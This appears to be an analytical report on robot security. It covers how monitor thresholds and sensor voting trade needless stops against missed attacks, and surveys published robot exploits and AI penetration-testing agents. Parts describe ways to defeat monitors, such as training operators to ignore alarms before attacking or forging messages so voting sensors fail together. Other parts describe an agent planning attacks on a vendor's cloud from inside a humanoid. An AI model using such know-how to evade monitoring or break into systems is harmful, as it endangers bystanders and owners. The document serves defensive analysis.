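A monitor can make fewer mistakes by taking several readings before it decides. Suppose a false reading occurs once in 10,000 seconds, and the monitor stops the robot only after two bad readings in a row. If the readings were independent, the false-alarm rate would drop to one in 100 million. In practice they are not independent, because a dirty camera lens will produce the same false reading every second until someone cleans it. Waiting for the second reading also adds a second's delay. Even at 250 millimetres per second, the speed limit for teaching a factory arm by hand, the arm can travel 25 centimetres in that time.

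The cumulative sum (CUSUM), a common method, handles this more flexibly. Each second, the monitor compares what the robot did with what a model of the robot predicted, and turns the difference into a score that is below zero on average in normal operation. It keeps a running total of the scores, never letting it fall below zero, and raises an alarm when the total passes a set level. The total can therefore build up over several odd readings in a row, while the effect of a single one soon fades. *OT-DETECT* (2026) proves that, for a detector with this kind of running score, a higher alarm level protects better against false alarms but makes missed attacks and delays more likely. If evidence of an attack builds up slowly, the detector needs more time to keep false alarms and missed attacks within their limits.

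Ghafouri, Abbas and colleagues (2016), in *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments*, choose the alarm level on the assumption that the attacker knows it and picks the worst moment to strike. The defender's loss over T time steps is

C × FP × T + the damage done between the start of the attack and its detection

where C is the cost of investigating one false alarm and FP is the false-alarm rate. Raising the alarm level makes the first part smaller and the second part larger. With a fixed level, the defender has to prepare for the most dangerous moment and puts up with needless alarms the rest of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore let the level change, with a charge for each change, so that the detector becomes more sensitive when an attack would do more damage. In their simulation of a city's water network, the changing level cost the defender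 less than the best fixed one.

A warehouse could do the same by making its monitors more sensitive whenever a person is near a robot. This is plainly sensible for a wheeled robot. With a humanoid, a nearby person makes both a missed attack and a fall more dangerous, so the best sensitivity could be higher or lower.

### Voting between sensors

Another way to reduce errors is to have several sensors vote. Suppose each sensor signals a stop in 1% of checks when there is no danger, and misses 1% of dangers, independently of the others.

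Assuming sensors err independently, each missing 1% of dangers and raising a false alarm in 1% of safe situations, we can compare three ways to combine them. If either of two sensors can stop the robot, a danger gets through only if both miss it, with a probability of 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. But the robot stops needlessly if either raises a false alarm, with a probability of 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%. If both sensors must agree before the robot stops, it misses 1.99% of dangers and stops needlessly in 0.01% of safe situations. With three sensors and a majority vote, the robot makes a mistake only if at least two sensors are wrong, with a probability of 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%, for each kind of error.

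| Sensors that must call for a stop | Needless stop | Missed danger | Sensors an attacker must control to hide a danger | Sensors he must control to force a stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only one | 1% | 1% | 1 | 1 |
| One of two | 1.99% | 0.01% | 2 | 1 |
| Two of two | 0.01% | 1.99% | 1 | 2 |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% | 2 | 2 |

Industrial safety equipment shows the same pattern. In a worked example in *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification*, going from a single channel to one-of-two makes a dangerous failure about 48 times less likely and a needless shutdown twice as likely. Two-of-three makes both about 15 times less likely. *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, a set of lecture slides by Lundteigen and Rausand, summarizes the effect of adding channels that can each trigger a stop: "the more safe, the more prone to spurious activations".

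These figures hold only if the channels fail independently. Safety engineers allow for shared causes, such as a power cut that affects every sensor, by assuming that a fraction β of each channel's failures hits all the channels at once. If β is 10%, a two-of-three vote misses about 0.12% of dangers instead of 0.03%, and most of the misses come from shared causes. Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, notes that several channels so rarely fail at the same moment for separate reasons that engineers can often count only the failures with a shared cause.

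An attacker can make several sensors fail together. If three sensors send their readings through the same middleware, an attacker who can forge messages there can make all three miss a danger or signal a false stop. When the attacker hides a danger this way, the miss rate is 100%, however reliable each sensor is. Adding a fourth or fifth sensor on the same network won't help.

Voting still helps when the attacker can reach only some of the sensors, as the last two columns of the table show. If k of n sensors must signal a stop, the attacker has to manipulate n − k + 1 of them to hide a danger and k to force a stop. These two numbers add up to n + 1, so for a given number of sensors, lowering k makes dangers harder to hide but stops easier to force. The only ways around this are to add sensors or to make them harder to attack together. A misleading poster may fool three identical cameras but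 not a force sensor in the robot's wrist, and a forged network message cannot change the signal from a sensor with its own wire to the safety circuit.

### What the safety standards count

Engineers who design safety systems have long distinguished the same two errors. They call it a dangerous failure if the system does not act when it should, and a spurious trip if it acts unnecessarily.

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, classes a fault that triggers a needless activation as a "safe failure" because the activation puts the equipment in a safe state. This is true of a valve that shuts off a gas pipe, but Lundteigen and Rausand give the counterexample of an airbag that inflates while someone is driving. A humanoid that falls over when it stops on a false alarm is similarly dangerous. A designer who classes all of the humanoid's needless stops as safe failures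 will overlook these falls, which are the monitor's most dangerous effect.

Restarting may be unsafe even where stopping is safe. The abstract of *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry* (Lundteigen and Rausand, 2008) lists lost production, stress on components and hazards during restoration among the results of needless activation. Ye adds that people make mistakes when they investigate and restart a process. C_FP, the cost of a needless stop, should include these harms, so it may be well above the value of the lost work.

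IEC 61511, a related standard for the process industry, requires designers to set a maximum rate of spurious trips for each safety function, according to Ye. The standard gives no formula for calculating that rate, and Ye says safety engineers, who are preoccupied with dangerous failures, often ignore the requirement.

For machinery, the main measure in ISO 13849 is the average frequency of a dangerous failure per hour, the same kind of figure that Doosan gives for its emergency stop. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2026) provides new formulas for this frequency in designs with one or two channels. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide from the German accident insurers' association, explains that designers must also specify the intended safe state, the permitted response time and what the machine does when it loses power. All three are useful things to ask about a walking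 robot.

None of this covers an attacker who deliberately makes a function fail. DGUV notes that ISO 13849-1 leaves out IT security, apart from a warning that it can affect safety functions. The scope of the third edition of IEC 61508 (IEC, 2026) requires designers to consider security in the hazard and risk analysis, but it sets no other requirements for malicious action and refers them to separate security standards. Voting on this edition closes in November 2026, and The 61508 Association expects it to appear in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). A robot could therefore meet both standards' requirements for the rate of dangerous failures without anyone having estimated how often an attacker could cause one.

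### Slowing down, limiting force, asking someone

We have considered only two responses so far, but a robot can also slow down, limit the force of its movements or ask a person for help. Less disruptive responses make sense at lower levels of suspicion.

Suppose that slowing down for a while costs $5 and prevents half of the harm from a $5 million attack, while a full stop costs $500 and prevents all of it. Slowing down is better than carrying on once the probability of an attack passes $5 divided by $2.5 million, or two in a million. Stopping is better than slowing down once the probability passes $495 divided by $2.5 million, or about 0.02%. Between those two probabilities, the robot should keep working slowly. If the robot is a humanoid and a full stop does $100,000 of expected harm, the upper threshold rises to 4%, so it should work slowly over a much wider range of probabilities.

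A monitor that only slows the robots can also raise more false alarms before it loses money. It saves $2.5 million a year, which covers the cost of 500,000 needless slowdowns, or about one in 21,000 decisions. That limit is 50 times as high as the one for a monitor that stops the robots. A monitor that slows them would still lose money if it raised one false alarm in 10,000 decisions.

*Performance and Resilience of Cyber-Physical Control Systems with Reactive Attack Mitigation* (2019) reaches a similar result for control systems that respond to an alarm by trying to correct the attack's effects. When the correction is accurate, false alarms do very little harm and the operator can choose a sensitive detector. An inaccurate correction makes false alarms so damaging that the operator has to choose a less sensitive detector. Improving the response can therefore substitute for improving the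 detector.

Limiting force works in the same way where the danger comes from pushing or crushing, as long as the robot can do its job gently. It does little to protect someone standing under a heavy load that the robot is carrying. The limits belong in the motor controllers or the safety circuit, because an attacker who controls the main computer could remove any limits enforced there.

Anderson and Shumailov argue in *Situational Awareness and Adversarial Machine Learning* that falling back to cautious behaviour is often the most practical defence for machines that rely on neural networks. They say it is much easier to detect a misleading input than to build a network that no such input can fool. In one of their methods, engineers train a network to avoid certain internal patterns, called taboos. If one later appears, the network has probably met an input unlike anything in its training,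 and the system can raise an alarm. Different copies of the network can have different taboos, so an attacker who gets past one copy may still trip the alarm in another. They also warn that even a simple fallback can be hard to carry out, since a driverless car that should slow down and stop in its lane may be unable to locate the lanes correctly.

Asking a human is useful only if the human can answer in time. Anderson and Shumailov think this rules out asking during suburban driving, since even safety drivers in the car react too slowly, and staff in a distant call centre would do worse. Asking can work for a lawnmower that can wait ten minutes for an answer. Checking alarms also costs money. If each alarm takes two minutes to check, 2,880 alarms a day take 96 hours, or a full eight-hour shift for 12 people.

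### Alarms set off on purpose

An attacker, such as a competitor, an extortionist or a protester, may want the robots to stop. If the monitor is sensitive, he can trigger stops without taking control of any robot. Stopping all 1,000 robots in the fleet at once would cost their owner $500,000 at $500 a stop, and the attacker could do it again the next day. A lower stopping threshold makes this easier.

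In one version of this, which Anderson and Shumailov call "stress jamming", an attacker floods an area with misleading images or signals to push robots into their degraded modes. Because an image that fools one neural network often fools others, the attacker may be able to affect many machines without knowing much about any of them. Anderson and Shumailov worry that an adversary could block a country's streets with stationary robotaxis by jamming or faking satellite navigation signals. They also point out that protesters, such as delivery drivers who fear for their jobs, could stop robot vehicles by walking in front of them.

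The stopping rule works badly against attacks meant to make the robot stop, because it treats all attacks alike. A monitor may correctly detect interference and still make things worse by stopping the robot, if that is what the attacker wants. So p should be the probability of an attack that stopping would defeat. The models of the best alarm level have a similar gap. In the model by Ghafouri and colleagues, the number of false alarms depends only on the alarm level, and the attacker gains nothing from them.

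Designers can make forced stops less rewarding for attackers. If two independent kinds of sensor must agree before a full stop, an attacker has to fool both, but the robot will also miss more dangers. If robots respond to a suspicion by slowing down first, the attacker can only slow them, which costs the owner $5 each time in the example above. Neither measure helps much against someone who walks in front of a robot, because the robot should stop for that person.

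### Alarms that nobody believes

At the break-even rate of one false alarm per million decisions, the people who run the fleet would see about 29 false alarms a day and one real attack a year. They would soon stop believing the alarms, although an automatic system could keep responding to each one until someone switched it off.

Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff cope with false alarms, so he turned to studies of power stations, paper mills and ships. He took these to suggest that most operators completely lose faith in a device by the time half of its alarms are false. The imaginary fleet could have only one false alarm a year if half of its alarms were to be real. If a person has to take each alarm seriously, a monitor may therefore need 10,000 times fewer false alarms than it would need for an automatic stop to be worthwhile.

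Operators sometimes do more than ignore an alarm they distrust. Ye warns that they may bypass a safety function that trips too often, temporarily or permanently. DGUV reports that the 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 now requires designers to minimise people's motives to defeat safety functions. If a warehouse manager switches off a monitor after a week of needless stops, its detection rate falls to zero, whatever it was in the laboratory. This risk adds to the harm from each false alarm, and the simple formula omits it unless someone includes it in C_FP.

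Attackers can exploit this distrust. Axelsson cites advice from 1948 that a burglar should tackle an alarm system during normal working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms. Someone planning to attack a robot fleet could set off harmless alarms for a month, wait until the operators raise the threshold or stop looking, and then attack. Operators could counter this by investigating any sudden rise in false alarms as a possible attack.

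### Should injuries have a price?

Many people will object to a rule that weighs an injury against $500 of lost work. The objection is serious, especially because the company saves the $500 while the risk of injury usually falls on someone else.

Elkan notes, however, that costs can be anything, including lost time or the severity of an illness, and that multiplying all of them by the same number changes no decision. The threshold depends only on how many needless stops are as bad as one missed attack. Where both errors cause injuries, as with a humanoid that may fall on someone, the owner can compare injuries instead of money. An owner who refuses to compare them still has to choose, but without knowing which choice hurts more people.

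Even where a needless stop only interrupts work, a robot can't stop at every risk of injury, because the probability of an attack is never exactly zero and the robot would never move. Any threshold above zero implies a price for a missed attack, whether or not anyone has written it down. An owner who loses $500 per needless stop and stops the robot only when the probability of an attack reaches 1% is behaving as if a missed attack cost $49,500. That is far too little if the attack could cripple someone, and writing the figure down makes this easier to see.

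A better answer to the objection is to take the decision about injuries away from the owner. A regulator could limit the risk to bystanders, and the owner could then reduce needless stops as far as that limit allows. Safety standards already work roughly like this when they set how reliable a safety function must be. The limit still implies a price for an injury, but the owner can no longer lower that price to keep the robots moving. Regulators would find such a limit harder to set for attacks than for worn-out parts, because they can estimate from past records how often a part fails, while the number of attacks depends on what attackers decide to do.

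## Tests of robots on sale by human researchers

The number of people who attack robots will depend partly on how much it costs to find a way to hack them. Researchers who buy robots and take them apart have published some of these costs, which can replace the invented figures used so far.

### How people test a robot

*Combining Experimental and Analytical Methods for Penetration Testing of AI-Powered Robotic Systems* (Abakumov and Kharchenko) divides a penetration test into five stages: planning and reconnaissance, scanning for weaknesses, gaining access, keeping that access, and reporting. Because a robot has many parts that accept commands, testers may repeat the middle stages several times.

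Researchers usually open the robot first, identify its computers and radio chips, and look for connectors that the factory used for debugging. They list the wireless services that strangers can reach and check what the robot accepts without a login. They get a copy of the firmware, the software stored on the robot, and search it for passwords, keys and coding mistakes. The phone app is often the easiest part to study, because testers can turn it back into something close to source code and see how the robot checks that the app belongs to its owner. They test the manufacturer's cloud only as far as they are allowed to.

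Abakumov and Kharchenko describe a study in which researchers examined how a Universal Robots arm installs updates, using only a simulator. The researchers found four previously unknown flaws that could have led to a complete takeover. Abakumov and Kharchenko also suggest saving testing time by combining penetration tests with analysis done on paper, such as an attack tree, which starts from the attacker's goal and branches into the ways of reaching it.

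### A week for a robot dog, three months for a humanoid

The Go2 is a robot dog made by Unitree, which also makes the G1 humanoid. In *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells*, Laflamme (2026) describes how he and another researcher split the price of a Go2, bought a $400 controller, and spent seven days testing the robot in the other researcher's home. The robot arrived on 24 October 2025. Within two days, they had found a flaw in its middleware that let them run their own programs without logging in and take full control of its computer.

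An online community had published tools for unlocking the Go2, and the two men used them to install an older version of its firmware. They could enter this version through a flaw that other researchers had published a month before. When Unitree asked them to repeat their attack on a newer version, it failed because Unitree had blocked their route to the vulnerable code, though it had not fixed the code itself. On the same day they found another route to that code, through data stored in the phone app.

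The researchers found the flaws in a week. They gave Unitree the technical details on 30 October, and Unitree released an update 117 days later, on 24 February 2026. Laflamme expects the education edition of the robot to keep one of the two flaws because of what its customers need to do with it. A week after the two men sent their report, somebody passed it on without their consent. A researcher at a Chinese laboratory posted it publicly, apparently in good faith, so anyone who saw it could have learned about the flaws without searching for them. The researcher later took it down.

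The G1 was harder to take over. According to Paganini's *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (2026), Laflamme spent about three months on the $20,000 robot before he could do it without plugging in a cable. Paganini puts Unitree's reward at $5,000, while Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) gives $6,700. Either way, an independent researcher who had to buy the robot would have lost money, which limits how many people will do this work honestly.

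These figures support the premise that searching for flaws requires few resources, but only for someone who already has the skills. A week or three months of an expert's time is worthwhile for a criminal group that expects to earn from the attack, but far too much for a casual vandal. Once a working attack is public, though, the vandal can copy it without doing that research.

### The same flaws in 2017 and 2026

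*From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026), by a researcher at the security firm IOActive, describes a 2017 survey that the researcher conducted with a colleague, Cesar Cerrudo. They examined more than a dozen robots from makers including SoftBank, UBTECH and Universal Robots, found nearly 50 flaws, and took control of industrial arms designed to work beside people. The flaws included network services that required no login, unencrypted communications, and updates that the robot installed without checking who had made them. Four of six vendors replied. Two promised fixes that they never made, and one flaw was patched more than a year later.

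In 2018 IOActive infected SoftBank's NAO and Pepper robots with demonstration ransomware, which disrupted their work and disabled the factory reset. Such an attack costs the owner money even if no data is stolen, because the robot can't work.

The April 2026 review concludes that little has changed. Its main evidence is the lawnmower, exoskeleton and window cleaner that an AI agent had tested a month earlier, none of which had the basic protections that IOActive recommended in 2017. But the 2017 robots included factory arms and humanoids, while these three are consumer products from other makers. The comparison therefore shows that newer companies repeat old mistakes, but not whether the older companies have improved. The reviewer also worked on the 2026 tests with Alias Robotics, so the review is not independent of them.

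Vendors respond to researchers in different ways, so IOActive's complaint that vendors still ignore researchers is only partly right. Hypershell, which makes the exoskeleton, replied that it was not accepting security reports. Unitree stopped answering one pair of researchers in July 2025 but opened an official reporting programme that November. Laflamme praises Unitree's security team for prompt and respectful replies.

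### How far one flaw reaches

The recent cases differ less in how clever the attack was than in how many robots it could reach and who could repair them.

| Case | Kind of flaw | Possible reach | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniPwn: four Unitree models, September 2025 | Same key in every robot, unchecked input during Wi-Fi set-up | Robots within Bluetooth range | Unitree said it had finished most fixes |
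| Yarbo garden robots, May 2026 | Same administrator password in every robot, remote access that owners can't turn off | More than 11,000 machines, by the researcher's estimate | Partial |
| Universal Robots arms, 2026 | Unchecked commands accepted without a login | Arms with one service switched on, from the same network | Update that each customer must install |
| Shark vacuums, July 2026 | Permissions too broad in the cloud | Other vacuums in the same cloud region | Complete, with no action by owners |
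| UniBLEed: Unitree G1 EDU, August 2026 | Missing ownership check in the cloud, memory error in the robot | Robots within Bluetooth range | Cloud repaired in July, firmware update in September |
| Ghost Robotics Vision 60, reported December 2026 | No login on the control system | Anyone on the robot's own Wi-Fi | None reported |

An attack that works on one robot can work on many if they all share a secret. In the UniPwn case, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre found that Unitree had built the same encryption keys into all its affected robots. Anyone who knew the keys could pose as the owner during Wi-Fi set-up and insert commands, which the robot ran with full system rights. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) calls this the first major public exploit of a commercial humanoid that it knows of. An exploit here means a working method of attack,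 whether or not anyone has used it on a victim. The researchers warned that an infected robot could take over others nearby without human help. GCVE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), a public record of the flaw, lists only a proof of concept and marks the attack as not automatable, so the risk of such spread is at least disputed.

Makris later found a similar weakness in the robots of Yarbo, which sells a tracked base for about $5,000 with attachments for mowing grass and clearing snow. According to Хакер's *Исследователь нашел бэкдор и множество уязвимостей в газонокосилках-роботах* (2026), an article in a Russian security magazine, he could drive the machines remotely, start their blades and watch through their cameras. In a demonstration, he steered somebody else's mower towards a journalist from The Verge who was lying in front of it. He also says that a remote operator can release the mower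 after someone has pressed the physical emergency stop. If so, a bystander could press the button and still get hurt, because it does not work independently of remote control as a factory robot's safety circuit does.

The UniBLEed attack started with an encrypted key that the G1 gave to any Bluetooth device that requested it. Unitree's cloud would decrypt the key for anyone with an account, without checking who owned the robot. Laflamme could then make the robot join his Wi-Fi, and he used a memory error to take over the computer that runs its motors, camera and speaker. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), published by Spain's national cybersecurity agency, classifies this as missing authentication for a critical function. Хакер's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026) reports that Laflamme reproduced the flaws on four robots, but he tested the spread from robot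 to robot on only two, in one room. He says an attacker could switch off collision detection on the 90-pound machine.

The attack depended on the cloud, so Unitree blocked the demonstrated version with one change to its servers before Laflamme published. Someone with access to the owner's account, or with a key obtained earlier, could still get in, and preventing that required new firmware. On 28 August, The Hacker News wrote in *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) that it could not confirm that any firmware version fixed the problem. Unitree released a version on 1 September that reportedly does, though Laflamme has not checked it himself.

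The Shark case shows most clearly how scale can help both an attacker, who can reach a huge fleet through one flaw, and the maker, which can protect that fleet with one repair. Each vacuum held a digital certificate for talking to the cloud, and a researcher known as tokay0 found that a certificate taken from one vacuum could send commands to others. He tested this on two vacuums he had bought and obtained the second one's stored map, its Wi-Fi password and, on models with a camera, live pictures. When he watched one cloud region for a day, he saw more than 1.5 million serial numbers, of which about 674,000 gave the kind of reply linked to the command feature. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., nobody hacked those vacuums. SharkNinja, the maker, then fixed the flaw for all of them in its own cloud.

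Factory owners have to do more of the work of securing their robots themselves. Vera Mens of the security firm Claroty found a flaw in the software of Universal Robots' arms that lets someone on the same network run commands without logging in. TechRadar's *Security of your network is essential to security of your robot* points out that the maker's patch works only once a customer installs it. An attacker must also be able to reach the arm's network port, which corporate firewalls typically block from outside, and no one had reported an attack using the flaw when it became public.

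The Vision 60 is a four-legged robot that armed forces and security teams use. According to a summary by Modern Robotics & A.I., INCIBE's advisory covers three flaws that Spanish researchers found in the robot's controller app. Anyone connected to the robot's internal Wi-Fi could watch its cameras, steer it or trigger its emergency stop. An attacker could also join a session without the operator noticing, or cut the operator off and keep control. An intruder could use the emergency stop to get past a patrol robot.

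### Reading the flaw counts

On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, launched a database of published flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. Modern Robotics & A.I. report the results of its first analysis, which uses data up to 16 November:

- Attackers could exploit 897 of 1,134 assessed flaws (79%) over a network or from nearby. Only 8 required them to touch the hardware.
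- Of 255 flaws specific to robots, 167 (65%) were open to an attacker on the network who had no login and no help from the user.
- The group could confirm a fix for 127 of those 255 (just under 50%), compared with 90% for AI software.
- It judged that 81 of the 255 (32%) could have serious effects on physical safety.

The 79% mostly reflects flaws that are not specific to robots, since at most 255 of the 1,134 can be. The figure for fixes is more relevant but also more uncertain. A flaw without a confirmed fix may have one that nobody has checked, as UniBLEed did for a time. Even after a fix is confirmed, the flaw may remain for years in robots whose owners never update them. The group says that the count of 81 dangerous flaws is its own assessment, and it did not demonstrate harm from all 81.

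The security company VicOne helped to build the database, and researchers behind its laboratory also organise the community's hacking event, the Robotic Hacking Village, according to the event itself. VicOne sells robot security, so it benefits from alarming totals, but it has also published a much smaller total than the database's. In July 2026 it said it had tracked more than 20 public security incidents and disclosures in 18 months. Both totals may be correct, because one disclosure can contain many flaws and the periods differ, but they can't both measure how dangerous robots are.

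All such databases have a selection bias, because people choose which robots to test. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on Unitree mainly because its robots are available and affordable. A long list of flaws in Unitree robots might mean that they are badly protected, or that many people can buy one and Unitree now pays for reports. A hospital robot that no independent researcher can afford may be less secure and still have no entries.

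People also choose what to report. After *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database (RVD)* (Mayoral Vilches, Usategui San Juan and colleagues, 2019) presented an earlier collection of flaws, some developers questioned whether robots needed their own database. In a robotics forum discussion titled *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database*, Joe argued that the general American database had few robot flaws because nobody had submitted them. People also rarely publish tests that find nothing, and a database of flaws wouldn't include them. Without those results, we can't work out what share of robots would fail a competent test.

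A successful attack on a real robot proves that the flaw exists in that version, which reading the code can't do, but it doesn't show how often criminals use the flaw. Water utilities also run machines over networks, and a utility that ranked the manufacturers Advantech and Unitronics by published flaws would have protected the wrong equipment. According to the security firm Securin's figures in TechRadar's *We need to stop confusing compliance with security*, Advantech had 48 official security advisories related to water and the most critical flaws, but none of its flaws appeared in the American government's catalogue of exploited ones. Unitronics had only two advisories, yet attackers used default or missing passwords to compromise at least 75 of its controllers in about two months.

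A single test also can't show how many flaws remain, but two independent tests can give a rough estimate. Suppose one team finds 12 flaws, another finds 10, and 4 appear on both lists. The second team has found a third of the first team's flaws. If its 10 flaws are also a third of the total, there are about 30, and about 12 are still undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find the easy ones. Real tests of the same robot are seldom this independent, since researchers read each other's work. But the G1 shows that flaws can remain after one is published, because eleven months after UniPwn exposed its Bluetooth set-up, Laflamme published another way in through the same function.

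### What European law asks of makers

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of products with digital parts to report security incidents and flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) lists three deadlines for reporting such a flaw, at 24 hours, 72 hours and 14 days. Makers must report a flaw only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious person has used it. On the public evidence, neither the Shark flaw nor the one in Universal Robots' arms would have qualified. In time, authorities could learn from these reports how often attackers use flaws in robots, which they can't learn from any database of flaws.

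The machinery regulation applies from 20 January 2027. According to HeadTopics' *ロボットの認識・動作に及ぶサイバーリスク、VicOneが実機を用いた攻撃デモで可視化*, a Japanese trade-show report, it requires that control systems not create a dangerous situation even when a malicious outsider interferes with them. A maker could meet this requirement without removing every flaw, by ensuring that no message from the main computer can defeat the safety functions. It would be hard to argue that a mower complies if a remote operator can restart it after someone has pressed the emergency stop.

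Most of the Cyber Resilience Act's other duties begin on 11 December 2027. Makers will have to assess and document each product's risks and, subject to that assessment, may not sell it with known exploitable flaws. For a declared support period, they must also test it regularly, repair flaws "without delay" and distribute updates securely.

Mayoral-Vilches argues that AI agents will make the resulting certificates outdated. A maker assesses the product when it goes on sale and again only if it substantially modifies it, so the certificate covers only the flaws known at the time of assessment. If an agent can search for new flaws at around $100 per attempt, a robot that passed may be easy to break into a week later, even though nobody has changed it. He adds that attackers are getting faster. In one collection of 3,549 flaws matched with exploits, the median time to an exploit fell from 771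 days in 2018 to zero in 2025.

The Act's requirements continue after certification. A maker who learns of a new flaw during the support period must repair it, whether or not the original assessment is still accurate, and must keep the risk assessment up to date. Mayoral-Vilches knows this but thinks that makers can't repair flaws before attackers exploit them. His figures don't prove that, because they come from a collection of flaws that all have exploits, and many flaws never get one. VulnCheck's count suggests that attackers don't exploit most flaws. He also concedes that agents are less capable than the headlines suggest. In one widely cited study, an agent exploited 87% of a small set of known flaws when it had their descriptions, and 7% when it didn't.

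The robots in this section provide little evidence for his view either. The shared password, the missing login and the cloud service that didn't check ownership were already present when the products went on sale, and a competent one-off assessment should have caught them. None of these robots had to meet the Act's main requirements, so we don't yet know how quickly a certificate becomes outdated for a robot that did.

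His argument is strongest for products whose software is slow to fix. Owners may keep a robot for many years, and a software change may need new safety checks before the maker can release it, so a walking robot could stay vulnerable much longer than a phone. He proposes that an AI agent should continuously test and defend each certified product, and supports this with a trial of his own company's defensive product. He admits that attackers could target the agent too and that continuous defence would cost makers money. Printing the end of the support period on the certificate would be a cheaper first step, since a buyer can't tell from a pass in 2027 whether anyone will still be fixing the robot's software in 2032.

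## Tests of robots by AI agents

Laflamme took a week to break into one Unitree robot and three months to break into another, and few people have his skills. If an AI security agent lets an ordinary programmer do the same work in an afternoon, many more people could attack robots. Small manufacturers could also afford to test their own robots.

### How an agent tests a robot

An agent consists of a language model, a set of ordinary hacking tools and a program that connects them. It starts by surveying the target, for example by listing the robot's wireless services and searching the phone app's code. The model then proposes a possible vulnerability, such as that the robot accepts Bluetooth commands without authentication, and picks a tool to test it. The program runs the tool and returns the output to the model, which judges whether the attempt worked and chooses what to try next. A human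 supervisor decides what the agent may access and stops it if it exceeds those limits.

More elaborate agents split up the work. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025) describes an agent called ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model assigns tasks to other models, up to eight at a time in the trial. Another part tries to reproduce each finding before the agent reports it. Language models can handle only a limited amount of text at once, so ARTEMIS regularly summarises its progress, clears the rest and continues from the summary.

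### Thirty-eight flaws in three robots

In a March 2026 study, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues gave their AI agent only the product names of a lawnmower, an exoskeleton and a window cleaner. A human operator oversaw the agent as it found the robots' network and wireless interfaces, tested them for weaknesses and built working attacks where it could. The researchers list 38 flaws and rate 30 of them as critical or high severity.

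| Robot | Reported flaws | Main kinds of flaw | What the testers reached | Maker's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hookii lawnmower | 9 (4 critical) | Debugging service without a login, same cloud credentials in every mower, default administrator password | 267 connected mowers | None reported |
| Hypershell exoskeleton | 12 (9 critical) | No Bluetooth authentication, unsigned updates, credentials left in the app | Motor commands, owners' data, the maker's support mailbox | Refused security reports |
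| HOBOT window cleaner | 17 (3 critical) | No Bluetooth authentication, unsigned updates, cloud credentials left in the app | 16 working commands, including motor control | None reported |

The agent used credentials stored on one lawnmower, together with the default password, to access the maker's message server. There it counted the 267 mowers in the fleet and confirmed that it could send commands to any of them.

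The agent also found privacy problems. The mower sent its position every 30 seconds without encryption and kept 456 megabytes of 3D maps of its owner's property. The testers found no way for owners to refuse this. Hypershell's servers gave out owners' e-mail addresses and records of their walks to anyone who could work out a device's number, and its support mailbox held an estimated 3,300 messages.

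Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues put the agent's working time at about seven hours, or roughly three hours if three agents work in parallel. They estimate that human experts would need 33 hours.

The researchers tried to contact all three makers before publishing. They did not request entries in the international catalogue of flaws because they think such entries do little to get products repaired. The flaws may therefore be missing from the databases that other researchers count, and owners have no official record where they can check whether a repair exists.

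### Seven hours against 33

Neither time comes from a controlled measurement. The agent took about seven hours to validate most of the flaws, so the rest may have taken longer, and the 33 hours are an estimate. According to the paper's abstract, the same flaws would once have taken months of specialised research. This claim is hard to reconcile with an estimate of less than one working week.

In the one reported comparison with people who actually did the work, a separate team led by humans examined the exoskeleton in about five hours, with similar results. If the agent spent a third of its seven hours on that robot, it was about twice as fast as the team. It may have saved more labour than that, since the team probably had several members.

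The agent also had expert help. Human operators guided it throughout, and the paper's authors include Laflamme and other professional robot hackers. They conclude that anyone with access to such tools can now find these flaws, but they don't report a trial in which a beginner used the agent. To test the claim, researchers would have to give it to people who have never hacked a robot and compare their results with those of similar people working without it.

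The total of 38 depends on what counts as a flaw. Two entries concern privacy law. Three more are the unconfirmed findings described earlier, two on the exoskeleton and one in the window cleaner's cloud service. Another entry is an open debugging port on the window cleaner, which the testers inferred from a chip maker's default settings but did not check. Without these six, 32 remain, and some overlap. For instance, the mower's unencrypted connection and the data it sends over that connection are separate entries.

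The paper gives no count of false findings, or of the findings the agent proposed and the operators threw out. The four unconfirmed entries are about a tenth of the published list, but experts had already screened that list, so the share of false findings among everything the agent proposed could be much higher.

Alias Robotics has a second commercial interest besides its agent, because it also markets a defensive product, the Robot Immune System.

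Even so, the most serious flaws are real. The testers drove the window cleaner's motors without logging in and got full control of the mower's computer. They acknowledge that these flaws were easy to find, and the products' makers had apparently given security little thought. Böhme and Falk's results on fuzzing suggest that the first serious search of any product will find many flaws. The study therefore supports the premise that attempts take little effort, but only for robots that nobody has properly searched before.

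### An agent inside a humanoid

The Unitree G1 is a harder target. In *Humanoid Robots as Attack Vectors* (2025), Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre call its security design the most mature they have seen in a commercial robot, despite the shared keys that made the UniPwn attack possible. They ran the same company's agent on the robot's computer to test whether it could use the robot to attack Unitree's cloud.

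The agent listed the robot's live connections, looked for weaknesses and drew up a table of possible attacks. It tried to log in to Unitree's message servers anonymously, but the servers rejected the attempt. It then prepared to log in with a digital certificate, but the researchers did not let it go ahead, for ethical reasons.

The agent planned an attack from inside the robot, but we don't know whether the attack would have worked. The researchers claim more than this in the abstract, where they describe an escalation to "active counter-operations". They also say that the agent set off no defences, but only Unitree could have confirmed this, from its servers' logs. They don't report how long the agent worked or how many of its findings were false. The agent also had a head start, because people had already broken into the robot and installed the agent on it.

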